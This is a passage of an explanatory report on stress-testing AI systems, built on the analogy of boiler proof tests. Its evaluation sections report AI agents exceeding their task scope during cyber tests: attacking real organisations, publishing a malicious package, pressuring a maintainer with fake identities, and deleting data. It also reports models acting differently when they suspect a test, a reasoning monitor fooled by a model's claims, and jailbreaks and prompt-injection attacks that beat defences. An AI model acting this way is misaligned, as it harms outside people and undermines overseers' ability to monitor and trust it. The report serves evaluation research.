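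The greatest weakness of repeated attempts is that they test only one query at a time. Asking one question a thousand times reveals little about a differently worded question, which has its own elicitation probability. The number of attempts made in service is also hard to limit. A developer can cap the attempts from one account, much as a safety valve caps pressure, but many people with separate accounts can together exceed that cap.

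### Sampling temperature

Raising a model's sampling temperature makes unlikely answers more common, so it might expose rare failures in fewer attempts. The service level is the temperature the developer uses, so if that is 0.7 and the tester uses 1.0, the proof factor is about 1.43. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix the temperature, which puts a firm limit on the service load, but anyone who downloads a model can set it higher.

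Broadwater's results do not consistently support temperature as a measure of load. In an initial calibration run on Gemma alone, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A companion paper by Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports the same rates, based on 100 answers per prompt at each temperature. The later four-model comparison, which used new prompts and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, did not show this pattern. The rates for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen changed little, and the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%.

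At temperature 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish and only about 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse, so a fall of about five percentage points in the total must have come mostly from less gibberish. Readers cannot tell from the total whether harmful answers became more or less common.

Dominance can fail because raising the temperature makes rare failures more common but common failures rarer. Suppose the model's first word starts either a refusal or a harmful answer. If the refusal is nine times as likely at a temperature of 1, the harmful answer has a 10% chance, which rises to 25% at a temperature of 2. If the harmful answer is nine times as likely at a temperature of 1, its chance falls from 90% to 75%.

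High temperatures can also hide dangerous answers that require many correct word choices in a row. Suppose a harmful answer needs 200 correct words, and at each step the correct word is 99 times as likely as its only rival. At temperature 1, the model gets all 200 right about 13% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds at each step drop to about 10 to 1, and the chance of a complete answer is about one in 200 million. A tester working at temperature 2 would see a lot of nonsense and miss a failure that ordinary users would encounter often.

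### Noise and difficulty in the input

Patients rarely describe their symptoms in textbook order. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on messier accounts. They used 240 cases in six groups of 40 and applied a different kind of stress to each group, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language, events out of order, or a patient who contradicts the laboratory results. They gave each model a clean and a stressed version of every case.

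The models performed similarly on clean cases but differed under stress, and the same stress could lower one model's score and raise another's. The table shows changes in a score for how completely, accurately and briefly the models extracted medical facts.

| Model | Change with irrelevant detail | Change with emotional language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.2% | −39.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | −14.3% | −20.2% |
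| DeepSeek | −10.3% | +24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −9.3% | +39.7% |

DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro performed better with emotional language than without it, so it would not serve as an overload for them. The study used only one level of each kind of stress, so it cannot show whether failures rise steadily as stress increases. A graded test could vary the share of irrelevant text in the records. If ordinary records contain up to 30% irrelevant text, testing at 45% would give a proof factor of 1.5, but the tester would have to try several levels to learn whether passing at 45% implies passing at 30%.

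Real patients are often upset, vague or contradictory, so these stressed cases come close to the service load and are arguably not overloads. A benchmark of clean cases is like a boiler test below working pressure.

Qwen-Int4, a compressed model that stores each weight in only four bits, produced an especially misleading good result. Under stress, it changed just 2.6% of its correct judgments about urgency, the lowest rate of all seven models, but irrelevant detail cut its extraction score by 60%. Shen and colleagues concluded that it seemed stable because it extracted too little from each case for the changes to affect its judgments. A boiler would similarly pass a pressure test if a closed valve kept the test water from reaching it. The tester therefore needs a second measurement to confirm that the load reached the system.

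The study is small. Clinicians at a single institution wrote the cases, and a language model graded the answers. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgments with contradictory patients, but that figure is based on nine reversals.

Difficulty ratings for whole tasks can also fail to rank the tasks by how heavily they load a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, solved 63% of Easy hacking challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones. The Hard challenges were therefore no harder for Astra than the Medium ones. Stormbreaker, a testing tool described by the US Department of Energy, can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails, much as a sample boiler can be loaded until it bursts. The point of failure marks a limit only if each step is harder for the model than the one before.

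### Expert effort

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

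This is real progress, but the ratio of 40 compares the strength of two systems and is not a proof factor. The experts attacked until they succeeded, so the two times resemble bursting pressures. A proof factor also needs a service load, which here is the number of hours a real attacker would spend. If that attacker gives up after one hour, the newer system can withstand about seven times the service load and the older one only a sixth of it. Nobody knows the true figure for real attackers, and nothing limits their hours the way a safety valve limits a boiler's pressure.

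A proof test would fix the load beforehand. If the developer expects attackers to spend 5 hours, the experts might attack for 20 hours, a proof factor of 4. The system would pass if none of them succeeded. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so each of those systems would fail a long enough test.

The result also depends heavily on the subject of the requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The developer had concentrated its defences on a narrow set of requests. Reporting only the five-hour result would overstate the model's overall resistance, just as rating a boiler by its thickest plate would overstate its strength. The Institute also found that, even within one subject, models answered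 some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Hours of effort have dominance only in a narrow sense. If one team fails for 20 hours, it also failed for the first five, but a different attack might have succeeded in less time. A model trained to resist a sophisticated attack that took experts 100 hours to invent can still fall to a simple 10-minute attack that nobody has tried, because the two exploit different weaknesses. Hours of effort measure how long an attack took to invent and, unlike pressure, do not load every weakness at once.

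The effort needed to attack a system almost vanishes once someone publishes the attack, as the older of the Institute's two systems illustrates. Davies calls attack time a rough metric and expects determined attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve. The Institute found almost no correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attack, so measuring a model's general ability can't replace such a test.

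### Training toward the worst case

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train it further, so testing the released version with its safeguards intact can badly underestimate the risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

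They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with a version of o3, another of its models, that did not refuse requests. It had judged o3 to be below its High capability level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model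 Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

The load in such a test is the attacker's investment, which a tester could measure in dollars spent on training. If the tester spends $2 million and expects attackers to spend at most $200,000, the proof factor is 10. Dominance is plausible as long as the tester keeps the most capable version found, since an attacker with a large budget can always stop early. A model that cannot do something after $2 million of training should then not be able to do it after $200,000. But no formula relates dollars to capability, so spending 10 times as much might give a large margin in capability or almost none.

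The result also depends on the tester's skill, because a better method might produce a more dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They found that taking the most common of several answers did not raise the scores, which is some evidence that they were near the limit of what the model could do. But tools built after release can raise that limit. The AI Security Institute reported that in late 2024, the best outside software for directing models on programming tasks raised their average success rate by almost 40%. Training in biology and cybersecurity also gives no assurance about other subjects.

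### How the load measures compare

Two of the six conditions depend more on the model and its users than on the load measure. A model's stored parameters do not corrode, but developers update them and attackers share discoveries, so it is hard to predict how protection will deteriorate after a test. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The table covers the other four conditions, using the illustrative proof factors given above.

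| Load measure and unit | Service level | Example of a proof factor | Dominance | Same failures as in service | Reaches every weak point | Service load has a known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts (answers) | Times people send the query | 1,000 / 100 = 10 | Yes, for one query | Yes | No, only the query sent | If the developer can cap attempts |
| Sampling temperature (a number) | The developer's setting | 1.0 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 | No | Doubtful at high settings | No, only the queries sent | If the developer fixes the setting |
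| Input noise (share of irrelevant text) | Share in ordinary records | 45% / 30% = 1.5 | Not shown | If the noise is realistic | No | No |
| Expert effort (hours) | Hours real attackers spend | 20 / 5 = 4 | Only for one team's attacks | Yes | No, varies by subject | No |
| Worst-case training (dollars) | Attackers' training budget | $2 million / $200,000 = 10 | Plausible, for capability | Yes, for open-weight models | No, only the subjects trained | Only by assumption |

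Testers can combine the measures to cover some of these gaps. For example, experts could write 200 different attacks, and software could try each one 1,000 times. The repetition gives dominance for each attack, and the variety of attacks tests more of the model's weaknesses. The test would still miss attacks that the experts did not think of.

### Overloads that service could never produce

A phone heated to 250°C will fail because its solder melts, so testers learn nothing about how it will behave in a warm pocket. AI testers have no figure comparable to PG-99's stress limit, so they have to watch for signs that the load is causing a different kind of failure. Broadwater used a temperature of 1.0 only for calibration, as a deliberate extreme, and went no higher than 0.8 when comparing models.

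Suppose 1,000 answers at the normal load include 20 that are harmful and 5 that are gibberish, while 1,000 answers at a higher load include 22 that are harmful and 180 that are gibberish. Total failures have risen about eightfold, from 25 to 202, but harmful answers by only a tenth. The extra load has mostly made the model incoherent. A tester who counts each kind of failure separately can notice this and return to a load at which the mix of failures resembles the mix in service.

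Hostile training can also be unrealistic. Users of an open-weight model can do it themselves, so it is one of the model's service conditions. But users of a model that runs only on its developer's servers cannot change its parameters, so a harmful answer after hostile training does not show that the safeguards in service are weak. A pass would still be informative, because a model that lacks an ability even after hostile training should also lack it in ordinary use. As with a boiler, the drawback of an excessive overload is that it rejects safe items.

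### Testing with the safeguards off

Before retraining, gpt-oss scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refused to answer. Refusals can hide what a model can do, so testers measuring capability often switch the safeguards off. If the model still cannot cause the harm in question, the developer does not need to rely on the safeguards to prevent it.

In late 2026 such a test had the opposite result. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models attacked it without human help. The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

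| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A developer could no longer argue that the two Astra models are safe because they lack the ability to break into a hardened network. How well they would do in ordinary use is a separate question. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because all of these conditions made success easier, they would have strengthened a finding that the model could not break in, but they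 weaken any prediction that it could break into a real company.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem, because the target was so hard. A model that fails against a hardened network may still break into a badly defended one. An easier target is therefore a more severe test of the claim that a model cannot break into networks, like a higher pressure in a boiler test. To show that a model lacks the ability, a tester should choose a target somewhat easier than the networks that need protection.

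Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to rely on safeguards, which need their own tests with all of them switched on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the remaining 8.5% by the success rate on Zero Energy would not give a probability of harm, because an attacker can repeat and change requests, and monitoring may catch some of those that the model does not refuse.

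### Capability buffers

Capability tests are imprecise, so a developer may want to act before a model reaches a dangerous level. A capability buffer is the gap between the level at which the developer acts and the dangerous level.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, once wrote such a gap into its rules. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter ones. This wording left the size of the gap to judgment. Anthropic replaced the 2025 rules in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with a procedure for external review.

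OpenAI created a buffer in another way. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before Astra's release, preliminary tests could not rule out this level, so OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof. Acting whenever tests cannot rule out a level makes the buffer as wide as the tests' uncertainty. Constantin reports that the Institute later said the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, which justified the early action.

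A developer would need a unit of capability to express a buffer as a factor. One candidate is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Suppose a task length of 15 hours marks the dangerous level and the developer acts at 10 hours, so the buffer is a factor of 1.5. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, new models would cross the buffer in a little under five months. If the length doubled every four months, they would cross it in less than two and a half.

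Growth in AI capability is harder to predict than the growth of a crack. In the spring of 2026, the best model the AI Security Institute had tested solved an earlier range in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute then spent five months building a much stronger range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, but both Astra models solved it the first time they faced it.

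## Running an AI stress test and the ways a pass can mislead

Like a hydrostatic test, an AI stress test has to follow a set order. The tester freezes the version of the system, states what will count as a failure, isolates the test, applies the load and records every failure. The developer then repairs what failed, and the tester repeats the test with fresh material. A mistake at any step can produce a pass that means very little.

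### Fixing the version

An inspector can identify a boiler by the number on its shell, but an AI system is harder to identify because its behaviour depends on the model's parameters, the developer's standing instructions, the filters, the sampling temperature and the tools the model can use. A test result applies only to the combination tested.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. They tested nine configurations of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The one with no added defence leaked all three secrets within ten rounds of attack, while one with a filter on its answers leaked none in 500 rounds, by the study's measure. Because the configurations performed so differently, a result reported only for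 "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would not accurately describe either of them.

Even the software that manages a long task can affect a test's result. When the record of a task becomes too long for a model to handle, the software replaces it with a summary. At many points in the record of one long hacking exercise, Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers acknowledged that they might shortly before one of these summaries, but about 40% did just after it.

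The tester should therefore save the whole configuration. If the system runs on the developer's servers, the tester can also send the same few hundred queries before and after the test. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, somebody changed the system partway through.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A boiler inspector knows before the test that a temporary closure is allowed to leak but a seam is not. AI testers have to decide for themselves what counts as a failure, and their decision can change which models pass. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on people unconnected to the exercise. They divided such an attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models investigated outsiders,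 seven sometimes developed and tested an attack, and six sometimes tried to deliver it. The number of models that pass therefore depends on which stage counts as a failure, and a tester who chose the stage after seeing the results could choose that number.

A criterion can also be too narrow. Deep and colleagues reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the configurations with the answer filter, although their six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000. The filter blocked any answer that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. The scoring program also counted a leak only if an answer contained the exact text of a secret, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions, so it could detect little except what the filter had already removed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could have passed through both. The result is good evidence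 that the filter stops exact copying, but it is weak evidence that no secrets leaked. Several members of the team work for a company that sells AI security testing.

A system that refuses every request would pass most tests of harmful behaviour. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in its study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for somebody else. The researchers counted how often the attack succeeded and how often the model finished the user's task, both under attack and without one.

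### Isolating the test

Filling a boiler with water for a proof test protects the crew whatever causes the boiler to break. In 2026, several organizations discovered that they had no equivalent protection when they tested models' hacking abilities.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In all four, the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a target computer. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems in scope. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

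The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages in protected environments. One of the systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

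According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they would have what a capable human attacker would have, including online tools. It ran one evaluation 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

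AISI had also made a configuration error, so in some runs the instructions wrongly led the model to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its scope. The error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the model acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. The behaviour began on July 25, and the security team noticed it on July 28 from unusual network traffic. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A boiler crew makes a similar mistake when it raises the test pressure but keeps the old hoses and fittings.

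Closing the connection is not always enough either. According to Anthropic's July report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its evaluations. By October it could resume most of the paused tests. Later that month, AISI (2026) stated the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Using water to proof test a boiler meets the same standard, because it prevents harm even if the shell fails.

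The safest choice is to simulate everything. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models generated the responses of every computer and website, so no action reached the real world. But simulated tests are less realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of these runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Testing a boiler with cold water has a similar drawback, since it leaves out the effects of heat.

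### Applying the load

Pressure pushes on every seam of a boiler at once, so a test can expose the weakest seam even if nobody knows where it is. A query to a language model tests only the weaknesses it happens to reach. An attacker searches for the weakest place and uses each response to decide where to look next.

Suppose a harmful request can be worded in 1,024 ways and only one gets past the safeguard. A tester who tries 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it. If an attacker could tell from each refusal which half of the remaining wordings contained the one that works, they could identify it in ten attempts, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Attackers learn far less from real refusals, but even a small hint can make them much more efficient than a random tester.

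Many developers test their defences with a fixed list of attacks, often ones that worked on older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and change the attack in response. They broke all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. The original tests of most of these defences had found success rates near zero. The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

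Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the defences' original scores, but they don't give a margin.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap. They tested several defences against prompt injection, took the most successful attack on each, and averaged the success rates. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points, which makes the average gap over both models 15.8 points. Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Adaptive attacks still succeeded up to 50% of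 the time against some defences that did very well against fixed attacks.

A pass can also mislead if the test is too short. Deep and colleagues first ran each configuration for 25 rounds of ten attacks. By then, every added defence except the two with the answer filter had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. When they continued for up to 500 rounds, five defences without the filter reached a critical leak, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. The leak scores gave little warning, staying low for most of each run and then jumping in a single round. A tester who stopped the most durable of the five at round 250 would have counted 2,500 attacks without a critical leak.

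Cracks in brittle steel can also break a boiler wall without warning, but an inspector can use the square rule for crack sizes to work out how close the wall is to failing. AI testers have no comparable rule for working out how many more rounds a defence will last.

The filter let no exact copy of the forbidden text through in any of the 500 rounds. It is ordinary software that compares the answer with a list of forbidden text, so an attacker cannot persuade it to make an exception. When Deep and colleagues removed it from a configuration with all their defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, all minor. Such a filter works where the developer can list in advance everything that must not come out, which nobody can do for harmful advice in general.

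The tester should fix the attackers' budget beforehand, tell them how the defence works, let them change their approach as they learn, and record whether they were still making progress when the budget ran out.

### Recording every failure

An AI failure can be harder to notice than water running down a boiler plate, because it may be only a few lines in a very long record. The run in which Mythos 5 published its package, for example, contains 1,881 actions.

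For its July report, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search left out a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and discovered the fourth incident, from January, in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

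An automated reviewer can wrongly accept a model's explanation of its actions. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring. A reviewer should therefore judge the actions separately from the explanation. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

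The record should also include the reasons for passes. The table gives the results from the eight models in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
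| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no practical way to continue. It might fail if the attack were easier or if a later version were more capable. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing, so a longer test might have given it a higher rate.

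### When the model recognises the test

A boiler test relies on the fact that a crack cannot respond to an inspector. Of the test's six conditions, this is the hardest to replace for AI systems, because language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the newer Anthropic models may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of this kind of test, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be under test, and the newer models did this much more often.

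A second test of two of the newer models gave a very different result. Anthropic built its own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, using an exercise that had no solution within its scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 had tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The tests used different situations and criteria, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they show that a rate near zero in one set of scenarios is weak evidence about the rate in another.

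A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may attack more freely than it would in reality because it thinks its targets are simulated, which makes the test too pessimistic, or it may behave better than usual because it thinks the test concerns its conduct, which makes the test too optimistic. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may be too high, while AISI's lower figures may be too low.

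Testers have to measure a model's awareness of being tested before they can correct for it, and their methods disagree. Mythos 5 mentioned a test of its conduct in 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The written reasoning may leave suspicions out. Anthropic cites evaluations in the Mythos 5 system card, the document it published about the model, as evidence that models do not always write down what they are thinking. Asking may also create the suspicion, and answers change with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm 13% of the time when Anthropic asked in the ordinary way, and 27% when the question included a promise that no operator would read the answer.

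One correction is to separate the runs by whether the model suspected a test. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, or 1%. If it said it suspected a test in 800 runs, and all 10 failures were among the other 200, the failure rate without stated suspicion is 5%. If it also silently suspected a test in half of those 200 runs, and behaved well in all of them, the failure rate when it suspected nothing is 10%. The tester can calculate the 5% rate but can only guess at the 10% rate, because it depends on how often the model was suspicious without saying so.

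Testers can also change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic and AISI did this with records of the real incidents. They restored the model to a point just before a harmful action, edited the record to make the target look more real, and let the model continue with simulated responses. At one such point, Anthropic's edits raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond its test environment stayed at about 45%. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. When asked separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When AISI added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

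These experiments are fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5's harmful behaviour did not depend on sincerely believing it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the target was live on the public internet, in every sample the model stopped using its original route, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The method works less well on a model that doubts everything it sees. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its edited-record experiments because the model was too likely to recognise the simulation. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The results were weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic trusts these tools less than what the model wrote.

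AISI recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has said the test is simulated, partly because some models also say this in ordinary use. Good behaviour needs a stricter standard. Until testers can show that Opus 5.5 would act the same way without suspecting a test, its result of zero applies only to tests.

### Repairing and testing again

After welding a leaking seam, a boilermaker can raise the pressure again and test the whole boiler, including seams that have not leaked. But when a developer fixes an AI system and repeats the same list of attacks, the repeat mainly tests the weaknesses that were just fixed.

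Suppose a system has 200 weaknesses, and a list of 500 attacks exposes 20 of them, one each. The system resists 480 attacks and scores 96%. The developer repairs the 20 weaknesses and runs the same list again, and the score rises to 100%. But 180 weaknesses remain, and a fresh list of 500 similar attacks would expose about 18 of them, for a score of 96.4%. Only 0.4 points of the 4-point rise reflect better resistance to new attacks, and the other 3.6 come from reusing the list that guided the repairs. The repairs would barely hinder an adaptive attacker, who needs to find only one weakness.

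A good repair removes the cause that several failures share. According to He and colleagues, many developers train models on attacks built from a few templates, and the models then resist those templates but not other ways of presenting the same malicious request. Their method rewards a simulated attacker for variety as well as success, and trains the model to check each action against the user's task. Each of six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. The result is promising, but the group that built the defence also chose the attacks, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their inventors' tests.

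Once a developer has used a set of attacks to adjust the system, a pass on that set is weaker evidence. A developer who expects five rounds of repair therefore needs at least five new sets, and should keep one more away from the people making the repairs. Anthropic did something like this for biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. It measured this tendency with an evaluation kept out of training, and found that more alignment training reduced it. That is better evidence of a general repair than a higher score on the training tasks.

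Replacing one boiler plate leaves the others unchanged, but retraining an AI model changes parameters that it uses for many tasks, and may bring back a weakness that an earlier repair removed. The tester should therefore rerun the old attacks to check for weaknesses that have returned, and run new ones to estimate what weaknesses remain.

Even new attacks can all miss the same situation. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no sign of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. None of them included a hacking exercise that both had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added such a test, and thinks it likely that other gaps remain.

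### What identical copies make possible

Stress testing an AI model has several advantages over proof testing a boiler. An overload can lengthen the cracks in a boiler, but a hostile query leaves a model's stored parameters unchanged. Testers can attack one copy of the model, discard it, and release an identical one. They can also run different tests on many copies at once, and restore any copy to an earlier point in a test and rerun it from there.

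In a real incident, Anthropic's internal research model broke into outside accounts, recognised that they were real, and stopped. It had probably stopped by luck, because when Anthropic restored it to earlier points and let it continue many times, it went on attacking in most of these runs. Someone who saw only the original run would have concluded that the model eventually corrected itself. A boiler inspector would see only one ending, because a boiler test can't be rerun from an earlier point.

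Repeated runs can also measure how quickly a safeguard wears off. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder came immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of runs. That rate fell to 55% when the model took one step in between, and to 40% when it took three.

The tester has to reset the files, accounts and websites along with the model, because traces of earlier runs can affect later ones. During AISI's evaluation in July, one agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Those runs were no longer independent, so counting them as separate tests would overstate the evidence.

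Identical copies also share every flaw that the test missed. Suppose each of 1,000 boilers independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous crack that escaped its test. About 10 will be dangerous, and there will almost certainly be at least one. If a model has a 1% chance of such a flaw, there is a 99% chance that none of its 1,000 copies has it and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of dangerous units is 10 in both cases. But the boilers would probably fail at different times, so their owners could inspect the rest after the first explosion, while an attacker who finds the model's flaw can use it against every copy on the same day.

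Test environments can share flaws in the same way. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so running more of that partner's evaluations would have repeated the error instead of exposing it.

A developer can at least repair shared flaws quickly, because one update can fix every copy on its own servers. Each lap-seam boiler, by contrast, needed its own inspection and repair. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

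## Turning AI test results into a stated margin and keeping it valid

Suppose a tester sends an AI system 10,000 queries and gets no harmful answers. The developer expects people to use the system a million times and wants to know how many harmful answers they might get. A boiler inspector would reason from the test pressure, but the simplest calculation for the AI system uses only the number of queries that produced no harmful answer.

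### What a clean result rules out

If each trial fails independently with the same probability p, the tester looks for the value of p at which the chance of n clean trials in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

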